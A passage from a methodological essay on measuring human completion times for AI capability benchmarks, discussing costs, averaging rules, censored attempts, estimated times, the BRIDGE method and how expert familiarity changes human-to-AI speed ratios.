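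| Average length of an attempt | Expected pay for one task |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | $600 |
| 8 hours | $4,800 |
| 40 hours | $24,000 |
| 167 hours (about a month of work) | $100,200 |

Thirty month-long tasks would cost about $3 million in pay, before recruitment, software or supervision. The cost would probably rise faster than this estimate assumes, because people fail more often at long tasks. METR's 2,529 hours would have cost about $137,000 at GDPval's average of $54 an hour, and skilled programmers usually charge more.

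Even modest costs can deter researchers. Gill and colleagues decided against a controlled human baseline for KNOWS because paying one person per task would have cost roughly $5,000, assuming three hours per task at $15 an hour. Using the 3.8-hour mean from their own edit logs raises the estimate to nearly $6,300, and also raising the pay to $54 an hour brings it to about $22,600. They spent about $4,300 on running the AI systems, so even the $5,000 baseline would have more than doubled the cost of the test runs.

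Long tasks are hard to time even when there is enough money to pay the experts. A professional with a job might spare ten hours a week, and at that rate a month of full-time work takes about four months. In that time, people fall ill, change jobs or lose interest, and nobody can accurately record every useful thought.

AI systems may improve faster than researchers can finish timing experts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes part of this uncertainty to the shortage of very long tasks, especially ones with measured human times.

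The tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In November, Kinniment and colleagues extended the measure to harder tasks and found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. To locate a horizon, researchers need some tasks that are shorter than it and some that are much longer. For a 54-hour task, twice the longest reported horizon, the formula gives a cost of $32,400 for three successful times.

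The November update also moved further from timing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. In one open-ended task, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. These comparisons are about the quality of the work and can be made without a human completion time.

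## Turning several attempts into one human time

When several experts do the same task, researchers have to combine their times into one number, and their choice of rule can more than double that number. Suppose four experts finish a task in 2, 3, 4 and 8 hours, and a fifth is still working when the session ends after 8 hours. An AI system does the same task in six minutes.

| Rule | Calculation | Human time (hours) | Speed ratio |
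|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two fastest | (2 + 3) / 2 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Median of the successes | (3 + 4) / 2 | 3.5 | 35 |
| Geometric mean of the successes | (2 × 3 × 4 × 8)^(1/4) | 3.7 | 37 |
| Arithmetic mean of the successes | (2 + 3 + 4 + 8) / 4 | 4.25 | 42.5 |
| All hours worked, divided by the number of successes | (17 + 8) / 4 | 6.25 | 62.5 |

Each rule measures something different. The mean of the two fastest times shows how long the task takes people who are quick at it. The median is the time by which half of the experts who will finish have done so. The arithmetic mean is the number of hours an employer should expect to pay for if one of the four successful experts, chosen at random, does the job. The last rule also counts the hours of the expert who didn't finish.

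The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the times and converts the result back into hours:

exp[(ln 2 + ln 3 + ln 4 + ln 8) / 4] = 3.7

On this scale, a person who takes twice as long as usual balances one who takes half as long, so very slow attempts have less influence than they do on the arithmetic mean. If the slowest expert had taken 16 hours instead of 8, the geometric mean would have risen from 3.7 to 4.4 hours and the arithmetic mean from 4.25 to 6.25. The median would have stayed at 3.5.

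### Why a few slow attempts matter so much

Completion times are usually skewed, with many fairly short ones and a few very long ones. Even the best expert needs some minimum time, but there is no limit to how long someone can spend on a wrong approach. Delays also tend to multiply. Someone who doesn't know the software may take twice as long over every step, and starting again after a mistake doubles that time again.

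Delays that multiply one another produce a roughly log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues found that METR's human times roughly followed this distribution.

Let μ be the average of the logarithms and s their standard deviation. The median time is then exp(μ), because half the logarithms lie below μ. To get the mean time, we average exp(x) over the bell curve, which means integrating a term with the exponent

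x − (x − μ)² / 2s² = μ + s²/2 − (x − μ − s²)² / 2s²

The last part on the right is just another bell curve, centred on μ + s², and its area is 1. That leaves a mean of exp(μ + s²/2), so

mean / median = exp(s²/2)

In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR says its average human times would be about 25% longer if it used arithmetic means instead of geometric means. If the times are lognormally distributed, the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean is exp(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the natural log of the times. A ratio of 1.25 gives an s of about 0.67.

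The actual spread is probably larger. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates s at 0.78 from tasks that more than one person finished. At that value, about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. The mean should also be 36% above the median, which seems to conflict with the 25%.

The small number of attempts explains the difference. With only n successes per task, a very slow attempt is often missing from the sample, and the expected ratio of the arithmetic to the geometric mean is

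exp[(s²/2) × (1 − 1/n)]

With an s of 0.78, this gives 1.22 for three successes and 1.26 for four. METR's longer tasks averaged between three and four successes, so the two figures agree.

The same spread limits how precisely a few attempts can measure the typical time for one task. With four attempts, the logarithm of the geometric mean time has a standard error of 0.78/√4, or 0.39, so the 95% range extends by a factor of about 2.1 in each direction. If the geometric mean is four hours, the task's typical time could be from just under two hours to more than eight. A study that times one person per task gives a very imprecise estimate for any single task, though its average over hundreds of tasks may be precise.

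### Totals need arithmetic means

Suppose a company has 100 jobs like the one in the example and divides them equally among the four experts who finished. They will work 25 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 8) = 425 hours, which is 100 times the arithmetic mean. A budget based on the geometric mean would allow only 372 hours, and one based on the median would allow only 350. The company has to pay for the slow jobs in full, so only the arithmetic mean gives the right total.

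A cost ratio for a whole set of tasks compares totals, so it needs arithmetic means too. METR wanted to measure difficulty instead, and Kwa and colleagues report that geometric means predicted the AI systems' success better than arithmetic means did. That is a good reason to use geometric means for time horizons. Anyone who uses METR's times to calculate labour costs should raise them by about a quarter, before allowing for failed attempts.

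### Averaging the two fastest

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the average of the two shortest valid times as the human time for each task, which favours fast workers. The benchmark, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, has 100 office tasks such as editing documents, spreadsheets and slides. Twenty people with basic office skills did the tasks without AI. At least two of them did each task, and a third joined if the first two times differed substantially.

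If only two people did a task, the rule gives an ordinary mean. If the first two people take 2 and 8 hours and a third takes 4, the rule drops the 8 and gives 3 hours, while the mean of all three is 4.7 hours. The researchers never drop a time for being unusually short. The rule does reduce the influence of unusually slow attempts, as Zhou and colleagues say, but employers pay for slow attempts too.

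The size of the bias depends on how much people's times differ. If times varied as much as they did in METR's data and three people did every task, the rule would give an average 35% below the true mean. The real error should be smaller, because many tasks may have needed only two people and times probably vary less for simple office work than for programming.

The published human average is 2.32 hours per task. GLM-5.2, the AI model with the best score, took 0.52 hours, so it was about 4.5 times as fast. If the published average understates the human time by 35%, correcting it would raise the ratio to 6.9.

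For the quality comparison, Zhou and colleagues instead used the highest-scoring human submission for each task. That submission may have come from the slowest worker, whose time they had dropped. The human baseline therefore combines the speed of the fastest workers with the quality of the best, and perhaps no individual achieved both. This makes the AI models look worse on both speed and quality.

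Some of the "valid" times must also come from people whose work failed the benchmark's final checks, because even the best human submission scored zero on 29% of the tasks. The human times would have been longer if these people had kept working until they passed.

### Attempts that never finish

The first four rules in the table ignore the fifth expert, who worked for eight hours without finishing, even though this attempt shows that the expert needed more than eight hours. Statisticians call such a time censored, meaning that they know only its lower limit.

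The simplest way to include it is to assume that anyone still working has the same chance λ of finishing in each short interval. The probability of still working after t hours is then exp(−λt), and the probability density of finishing at exactly t is λ exp(−λt). Multiplying the four densities by the fifth expert's probability of still working at eight hours gives

λ⁴ × exp[−λ(2 + 3 + 4 + 8 + 8)] = λ⁴ × exp(−25λ)

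This is largest when λ is 4/25, or 0.16 per hour. The estimated average completion time is 1/λ, or 6.25 hours. In general, the estimate is the total time everyone spent on the task divided by the number of people who finished it.

A constant chance of finishing isn't very realistic, because hardly anyone finishes a long task in the first ten minutes. Fitting a log-normal distribution to the same five attempts gives a mean of 5.8 hours and a median of 4.7. The median can also be taken directly from the five attempts, without assuming a distribution. Three people finished within four hours and two needed longer, so the median is 4 hours however long the fifth person would have taken.

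METR leaves out failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues say they would have needed far more attempts to work out how the chance of success rises with time for each task. They also wanted to exclude failures that have no equivalent in an AI system. Some baseliners lacked the necessary expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme made this worse, because baseliners could often earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another task.

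These reasons are sound for some failures. If someone guesses after 20 minutes and gets the answer wrong, we learn only that the task would have taken that person more than 20 minutes. If someone lacks crucial knowledge, they might not succeed in any reasonable amount of time, and an average that includes them has little meaning.

But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out every failure makes the human times too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. METR may therefore have underestimated how capable the AI systems were and how quickly they were improving.

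*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an extreme hypothetical example. One task takes between 1 and 10 hours and another between 1 and 100, with every time in each range equally likely. With an eight-hour limit, every recorded time would fall between one and eight hours, so if researchers managed to time both tasks, they would record an average of about 4.5 hours for each. The true averages are 5.5 and 50.5 hours. Only the success rates would differ, with 78% of people finishing the shorter task in time and 7% finishing the longer one.

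Researchers should publish the number of attempts and their lengths alongside the average time. Even the total number of attempts is unclear for METR's original data. In their main text, Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes in 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, but an appendix gives the same 286 successes in about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks. The failure rate is 49% by the first count and about 38% by the second.

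### The baseliners' own time horizon

Kwa and colleagues also scored the baseliners as if they were an AI system, fitting the usual curve to their successes and failures. The baseliners' 50% time horizon, the task length at which they succeeded half the time, was only about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task.

OpenAI's o3, one of the best models in the same paper, had a horizon of 110 minutes, longer than that of the skilled professionals whose times defined the scale. Kwa and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures because they think the human one is artificially low, mainly as a result of the pay scheme.

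*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that these human success rates, though imperfect, are a better standard than a fixed 50%. If only 30% of professionals succeed at a long task, an AI system that succeeds 40% of the time is more reliable than they are, but the task still counts as beyond its 50% horizon. This is a fair objection to reading a time horizon as the point where AI matches people. But a 30% success rate may just mean that most people decided the task wasn't worth the pay. Better-paid attempts would settle whether it does. Until researchers run them, the hour and a half is best read as a sign of how many baseliners gave up.

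### The November 2026 reanalysis

METR's review of its modelling choices in March 2026 did not cover failed human attempts, because including them would have required changes too large for that analysis. On 29 November, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that included failed attempts. It also accounted for the uncertainty in averages based on a few attempts and in estimates for tasks that nobody had finished.

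Counting the failed attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%, because AI systems succeeded at the same tasks but those tasks were now estimated to take humans longer. In the worked example, the log-normal fit raises the typical time by a similar amount, from 3.7 hours to 4.7, or 25%.

Random errors in the human times mattered less. Including them widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. Errors on different tasks partly cancel, and the intervals were already wide because of the choice of tasks, which METR says often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction on its own.

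An error that affects every task in the same direction doesn't cancel out. ErnestScribbler gives a factor of 2.3 for an error as large as the typical spread between people. That fits METR's measurement, since an s of 0.78 corresponds to a factor of exp(0.78), or 2.2. Such an error could easily arise if METR's baseliners were all somewhat slower or faster than the professionals a reader has in mind.

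Random errors in the human times can also make the strongest systems' horizons too long. A task with a recorded time of 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter one that people happened to do slowly than a longer one they did quickly, because the set contains few very long tasks. METR tried to estimate this effect by adding more random error to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7.6, although METR considers the result very uncertain.

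The two corrections change the estimate in opposite directions. Raising the 12 hours by 28% to 47% would give 15 to 18 hours, about twice the figure METR got by removing random error. Nobody has published an analysis that makes both corrections, so 12 hours may be too high or too low.

### Why the trend is more reliable than a single ratio

ErnestScribbler's corrections moved the doubling time by less than 10%, and a simple model of the trend shows why. Suppose the logarithm of the horizon h rises steadily with a model's release date d:

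ln h = a + b × d

The doubling time is ln 2 / b. If every human time is too short by a factor k, correcting it adds ln k to a but leaves the slope b unchanged, so the doubling time stays the same. A speed ratio is one human time divided by one AI time, so the same error makes the ratio too low by a factor k.

If the line is too high or too low, the dates it predicts are wrong. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the rate Kwa and colleagues found of one doubling every seven months. That error may be tolerable for someone who wants to know when AI systems will reach a one-month horizon. It is a bigger problem for a company that expects a system to be 60 times as fast as its staff and finds that it is 26 times as fast.

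The slope does change if the error grows with the length of the task, but only slightly over the whole period in the original paper. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is 11.7 doublings. If the short tasks were timed correctly but the long ones take twice as long as recorded, there were 12.7 doublings in the same period, and the doubling time is 8% shorter.

Recent trends are more sensitive to such errors because they cover fewer doublings. The increase from o3's 110 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's roughly 12 hours is about 2.7 doublings. The same twofold error at the long end would raise that to 3.7 doublings and shorten the doubling time by more than a quarter. METR reports that Tom Cunningham, a member of its staff, raised a similar concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks had no measured human times.

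Forecasts depend on the shape of the trend as well as its slope. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four different growth curves fit METR's results about equally well. The curves give similar estimates of past horizons but very different forecasts.

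## Estimating human time when nobody does the task

Researchers often have too few human attempts at long tasks to combine, or none at all, so they estimate the human time instead.

In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more in its suite from 14 to 31. The number of those with measured human times fell from six to five, so 26 of the 31 times (84%) were estimates, up from 57%. Nguyen and Fithian, who re-examined METR's results, put the share of estimates across the whole suite of 228 tasks at 29%, or about 66 tasks. This implies that about 40 of the 197 shorter tasks (20%) had estimated times. In November, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

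METR uses estimates partly because people often fail at hard tasks, which leaves too few successes for a reliable average. The hardest tasks, where a measured time would be most useful, are therefore the least likely to have one. Estimates can also change, and METR revised the human times of 26 of the 155 tasks it kept when it enlarged the suite. In May 2026 it added a warning to its published results that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

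### Forecasts by specialists

A specialist can estimate how long a job takes by listing its steps and adding up their times. The total tends to be the time the job takes if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a programmer allows three hours to write a tool, two to test it and one to document it, and there is a 30% chance of a bug that takes five hours to find. The steps add up to six hours, which is the most likely time, but the average is 7.5 hours.

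An estimate based on a similar past job allows for such trouble, as long as the two jobs are similar enough. Trying a small part of the work gives better information but costs more, and it can miss problems that appear only when the parts are combined at the end.

The HCAST contributor who described how time limits distort averages also found that the easy version of one task was rated at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. If the hard version takes people at least as long as the easy one, at least one of these ratings is wrong, and both may be. The 18 hours is at least 80% too high if the 10 is correct, and the 10 hours is at least 44% too low if the 18 is correct. Many benchmarks contain several versions of the same task, so researchers could check with very little effort whether any harder version has a shorter estimate than an easier one.

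In the two benchmarks with both estimated and measured times, the estimates were 24% too high for APEX-Agents tasks, which took people an average of 1.37 hours, and almost a third too low for FrontierFinance tasks, which took 18.3. A power law that passes through both averages is

estimated time ∝ (actual time)^0.77

If the exponent is below 1, estimates rise more slowly than the amount of work. Two averages from different professions can't establish a general law, and the exponent might be quite different for software.

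### Asking a language model

A language model can estimate the human time for thousands of tasks in an afternoon. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each model received the full task description, background such as the name of the software project, and examples that covered the expected range of difficulty. It had to give a single estimate of the minutes an expert would need and justify it.

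On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the models' estimates covered too narrow a range and barely distinguished between the longer categories of task. The examples in the prompt evidently didn't prevent this. Specialists made the same kind of error in FrontierFinance.

On Cybench, a set of security puzzles from hacking competitions, the models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently gave times that were too long. Some of that excess may not be an error, because Liu and colleagues compared the estimates with first-solve times, the times the first competitors took to find the answer. The models had to estimate how long an expert would need, and an ordinary expert takes longer than the first competitor to solve the puzzle.

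Researchers could have specialists correct a model's estimates instead of making their own from scratch. That would catch absurd figures with little effort, but specialists who see a number first will probably stay close to it. Researchers could test the model's estimates more fairly by having some specialists estimate the same tasks without seeing the model's answers.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, a post about a benchmark of machine-learning problems, relies entirely on language models to estimate how long a median AI researcher would need to solve the problems without AI assistance. The resulting time horizons doubled about every five months from June 2023 to February 2026, which the post describes as fairly consistent with METR's figure of about seven months.

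The agreement is closer than it looks, because METR's seven-month doubling time covers the whole period since 2019. For models released since 2023, METR found a doubling time of 165 days (5.4 months) with its original tasks and 131 days (4.3 months) with the enlarged suite. The agreement is still weak evidence that the human times are right, because the growth rate would be the same if every human time were twice as long. The post's author also finds it hard to say how much of one pattern in the results is real and how much comes from the models' estimates.

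### BRIDGE

Liu and colleagues use their own method to estimate the human time from which AI models succeed at the task and which fail. No human or machine has to read the task and guess how long it would take.

They begin with a table of models and tasks, in which each cell records a success or a failure. The tasks come from METR's original suite of 170, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, GDPval and MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. About half of the cells have a result. They then fit a standard formula from educational testing, where it serves to work out the difficulty of exam questions from pupils' answers:

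P = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

Here P is the probability that a model succeeds, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of success. Fitting the equation means finding the abilities and difficulties that best match the table, and this step uses no human times.

The difficulties have no natural unit, so the next step ties them to hours. For METR's tasks, which already have human times, Liu and colleagues fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of the human time h:

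ln h = c + m × b

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26, which makes m about 0.82. The same equation was then used to estimate the human time for tasks outside METR's suite from their difficulty. A task two units harder than a one-hour task would take a person 2.26² hours, or about 5.1 hours.

The line explained 81% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's times (an R² of 0.81). On the logarithmic scale, the remaining errors have a spread of √(1 − 0.81), or 44%, of the original. This is a large error in time because METR's tasks run from about a second to many hours. If the tasks' times typically differed from their average by a factor of 20, the typical error for a single task would be a factor of 20^0.44, or 3.7. The method can easily distinguish a one-minute task from a one-day task, but not a four-hour task from an eight-hour one.

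The estimated difficulties are stable. When Liu and colleagues deleted half of the results and refitted the formula, the order of the tasks barely changed (rank correlation 0.97). This shows that they had enough AI results, but not that difficulty for AI models matches time for people.

### How well BRIDGE did on other benchmarks

Liu and colleagues checked their predictions on two benchmarks whose human times they hadn't used to fit the line. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predicted times were between half and twice the first-solve time. The predictions explained less than half of the variation between tasks, with an R² of 0.45. On SWE-bench Verified, where each problem has one of four time categories, the predictions rose from each category to the next. On both benchmarks, BRIDGE did better than the two language models and a simpler method based on the share of models that solved each task.

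These results are encouraging, but neither benchmark measures how long the work typically takes a professional. Cybench records the times of the fastest competitors. The SWE-bench categories are themselves estimates, as Kwa and colleagues note, and they are so wide that a prediction in the correct category of one to four hours can still be wrong by almost a factor of four.

The Cybench figures also leave out every task that no model solved. Liu and colleagues had to exclude these because their difficulty can't be determined. If all the models fail, the formula gives that outcome the probability

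1/(1 + exp[a(θ₁ − b)]) × 1/(1 + exp[a(θ₂ − b)]) × …

which keeps rising as b increases. The results therefore set a lower limit on the difficulty but no upper one, much as an unfinished human attempt sets only a lower limit on the time. Any finite answer comes from the statistician's prior assumptions. Tasks that every model solves have the opposite problem. BRIDGE therefore can't supply times for tasks far beyond current AI systems, although those are among the most expensive to time by hand.

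Another problem is the assumption that task difficulty and human time follow a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between METR's 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. This weakens predictions of AI success from human time only within that range, but it is a bigger problem for estimating time from difficulty, because one level of difficulty could correspond to any time within a fifteenfold range. They also see no reason to expect tasks longer than those in the current suite to follow the same line.

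The line may not hold for other kinds of work either. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies in which human time predicted AI success poorly on video-understanding tasks and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This is a particular problem for GDPval's office tasks, because the line is based almost entirely on software tasks.

### Why inferred times can't show how AI compares with people

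BRIDGE estimates longer human times for tasks that AI models fail more often, which makes its estimates unsuitable for a speed ratio. Suppose a long translation takes a person 20 hours, while nearly every model does it correctly in two minutes. The true speed ratio is 600. Because nearly every model succeeds, BRIDGE might estimate a human time of five minutes, giving a ratio of only 2.5. It would estimate hours for a puzzle that people solve in a minute and most models fail, so the ratio for any model that solved it would be far too high.

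The errors would be largest on the tasks where people and AI differ most, which are the tasks a comparison is meant to find. A researcher could still use the method to fill a few gaps in a benchmark with many measured times, if the tasks without times resemble the ones people did.

Time horizons have a related problem. In BRIDGE, a model's 50% horizon is exp(c + mθ), which is its ability θ converted into hours with METR's line. Liu and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every six months. They present this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because METR's human times set the value of m, and at least 21 of those times were estimates too. The argument for using a straight line also relies partly on METR's trend. If AI ability rises steadily on the θ scale and the logarithm of METR's horizons also rises steadily, the two must be linearly related.

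In Nguyen and Fithian's results, a rescaled plot of the AI systems' estimated abilities looked almost identical to METR's time-horizon plot, even though the abilities had not been converted into hours. A method can therefore reproduce the shape of METR's trend without getting the human times right.

The two methods give nearly the same growth rate, but their estimates of the horizon itself differ by a factor of 2.4. BRIDGE gives the best model a horizon of roughly two hours, and Liu and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite was 289 minutes, or 4.8 hours.

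### Whether the errors average out

Researchers can defend rough estimates by pointing out that random errors cancel over many tasks. For time horizons this is largely true. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the average error over METR's 26 estimated long tasks has a typical size of only

exp(ln 3 / √26) = 1.24

The defence fails for speed and cost ratios, because these use totals. Suppose two tasks each take nine hours, but one is estimated at three times that (27 hours) and the other at a third of it (3 hours). The geometric mean of the estimates is still nine, but their total is 30 hours instead of 18, so the speed ratio is 67% too high. Adding more tasks doesn't remove this bias, because overestimating a task by a given factor adds more hours than underestimating it by the same factor removes.

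Independence is also doubtful, since one specialist may rate many tasks and forget debugging in all of them.

Errors that grow with the length of the task distort the comparison most. The table shows the effect of estimates that are right for one-hour tasks but rise only with the 0.8th power of the actual time, which is close to the exponent from the two benchmarks above. The example assumes that the AI system is always 100 times as fast as a person.

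| Actual human time | Estimated human time | Apparent speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 100 |
| 10 hours | 6.3 hours | 63 |
| 100 hours | 40 hours | 40 |

A reader of these figures would wrongly conclude that the system loses much of its advantage on long projects, although the system has not changed. Adding more 100-hour tasks would make this conclusion look more certain without correcting it.

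The same error changes growth rates, which a constant error leaves alone. If estimated time is proportional to the kth power of actual time, then

doubling time in actual hours = k × doubling time in estimated hours

If k is 0.8, a horizon that appears to double every four months actually doubles every 3.2 months. If specialists instead overestimate the time long jobs take, k is above 1 and progress is slower than it appears.

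METR's suite could contain such an error even if its estimates were equally wrong at every length, because METR measured most of the short times and estimated most of the long ones. Suppose the tasks with estimated times really took 1.46 times as long as estimated, as in FrontierFinance. Correcting the estimates would raise the long tasks' times by 38% on average and the shorter tasks' by 8%. On the enlarged suite, horizons rose from 121 minutes for o3 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 2.6 doublings. The correction would shorten the doubling time over that period by about 12%.

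Some measures are far more sensitive to their assumptions. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines an AI system's horizon as the task length at which its success rate crosses that of METR's baseliners. The horizon in the title is about 844,000 years. It can be that long because two curves that fall at nearly the same rate may cross only at extreme task lengths. If well-paid people did about twice as well as the baseliners, but only on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be 35.9 minutes. The post's forecast of when AI reaches human level changes much less, from early to late 2026.

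Researchers can check for errors of this kind only by timing some of the long tasks they have estimated. METR's five measured long tasks are too few. If measured and estimated times typically differ by a factor of three, the average ratio from five tasks has a 95% range of about a factor of 2.6 in either direction, which is too wide to reveal an error as large as the one in FrontierFinance. Detecting that error would take about 33 tasks. If each attempt takes eight hours at $100 an hour and half of attempts succeed, getting one successful attempt at each task would cost about $53,000 in pay.

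## Which human is the comparison: skill, familiarity, motivation and AI tools

Even an accurately measured time depends on who did the work. A programmer who wrote a piece of software can usually fix a fault in it much faster than an equally skilled programmer who has never seen the code. Pay and access to AI tools also change how long people take. These differences all change the ratio of human to AI speed, even though the AI system stays the same.

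### METR's contractors and maintainers

In a small experiment by Kwa and colleagues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers. The experiment used five issues (reported faults or requested changes) from one of METR's internal code repositories. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so there were six tasks.

Kwa and colleagues recorded how long the maintainers took and asked outside baseliners to attempt some of the same tasks. They also ran three AI models from 2024 on every task, at least five times each. Maintainers scored each solution 1 if the project could use it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes before use, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

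| Task | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Contractor's score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 | 81 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 | 113 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 | 69 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 | 93 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

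The range of 5 to 18 therefore comes from only four pairs of times, and in one of them (issue 9) the contractor did a slightly different version of the task. On issue 8, which has the smallest gap, the contractor's solution still needed changes, so the true gap is larger. The maintainers' times are all multiples of five minutes and are probably rounded. If the five-minute fix for issue 1 took between three and seven minutes, the contractor was between 12 and 27 times slower.

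The contractors' times predicted the AI results better than the maintainers' times did. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the models failed in about 30 attempts. o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes at the time. If β is 1 in the time-horizon formula, its predicted average success rate on the four tasks is 83% using the maintainers' times and 31% using the contractors' times. Its actual average score was 43%. Kwa and colleagues conclude that time horizons correspond better to the work of someone new to a project than to the work of someone who knows it well.

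### How much of the gap is familiarity

Maintainers have task-specific context, meaning knowledge that the instructions omit and most outside experts lack. They remember similar faults, know where to look in the code, and can judge whether their organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. Familiarity also helped them check work they hadn't done themselves. They took an average of 3.5 minutes to score an AI solution, compared with 8 minutes for contractors, and agreed with one another much more closely than contractors did.

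The contractors also lacked some general knowledge. They had to look up DVC, a tool for managing data and results, and remind themselves about bootstrapping, a statistical method based on resampling data. The AI models knew both but struggled with the larger codebase. The gap between contractors and maintainers therefore reflects both skill and context, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

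The times do suggest that much of the gap was a fixed cost of getting started. The three issues that took maintainers five minutes took contractors an average of 81, while the one that took maintainers 20 minutes took a contractor 113. A straight line through these two points gives

contractor minutes = 70 + 2.1 × maintainer minutes

If the 70 minutes are spent learning the project, a contractor who stays for ten issues that would each take a maintainer five minutes would need about 175 minutes. That is 17.5 minutes per issue, or 3.5 times as long as the maintainer, compared with 16 times for a single issue. On a job that takes a maintainer eight hours, the contractor would take only about 2.2 times as long. Four tasks are far too few to establish the formula, and longer jobs may require more learning, but the results are a good reason not to apply the factor of 5 to 18 to long projects.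 Researchers could test this by giving the same contractors several issues from one repository and recording how quickly their times fall.

Unfamiliarity takes up time even on tasks designed to need little context. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 sessions and found that baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a network connection.

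Familiarity can also affect how fast time horizons appear to grow. The human times for SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates were too short for their own baseliners, especially on the easiest problems, as expected if learning the code takes about the same time for every problem. Time horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models released in 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the difference in familiarity may partly explain the faster doubling.

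### Matching the human to the question

The experts in the main studies differ in skill and in familiarity with the tasks. GDPval's professionals averaged 14 years' experience and had built the tasks from their own work, so they knew the material unusually well. METR's baseliners had about five years' experience and were new to each task. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know how long their OfficeVal tasks would take a junior office worker, assistant or intern, and tested candidates only for basic office skills.

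METR's baseliners also differ from one part of its suite to another. METR employees did the tasks that take seconds, while outside contractors did the longer ones. Among the contractors, software engineers had more experience than specialists in machine learning or cybersecurity. Differences in human time between kinds of task may therefore be partly due to who did them.

A company considering giving an employee's work to an AI system should compare the system with someone who already knows the company's clients, files and habits. If the company would otherwise hire a freelancer for a single job, it should compare the system with a competent outsider and include the time the outsider spends learning about the project, because the company pays for that time. Someone who wants to know whether AI can match the best people in a field should compare it with leading specialists, and look at quality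 before speed.

These comparisons can give opposite answers. If an AI system fixes issue 1 in ten minutes, it takes twice as long as the maintainer but one-eighth as long as the contractor. Both ratios are correct, but the second would mislead a company that has its own maintainer.

*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that METR measures the wrong thing, because most software development depends heavily on context. METR made its tasks suitable for newcomers. The post instead proposes using tasks that need as much context as an ordinary programming job, and hiring people who already have that context. This is the right comparison for predicting when AI will replace employed programmers, but it is harder to run because few people know any one codebase well. A company can also give an AI system some of the missing context through documents and past discussions. METR's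 approach is better for measuring general ability, because it gives people and AI systems the same information.

The difference matters to anyone who applies a time horizon to their own staff's work. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of roughly 12 hours doesn't mean that it would succeed half the time on tasks that take a maintainer 12 hours. Dividing the horizon by 5 to 18 would give 40 minutes to 2.4 hours, and the line above would give about five hours. None of these figures is reliable, but they show how large the adjustment could be for work that depends on context.

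### Fast experts, slow experts and their fees

Slow experts make an AI system look fast, and very quick ones make it look slow. METR's note on the limits of time horizons acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. The size of the effect depends on how much people differ. With the spread that METR found in its human times (an s of 0.78), an attempt faster than 90% of others takes about 37% of the median time:

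exp(−1.28 × 0.78) = 0.37

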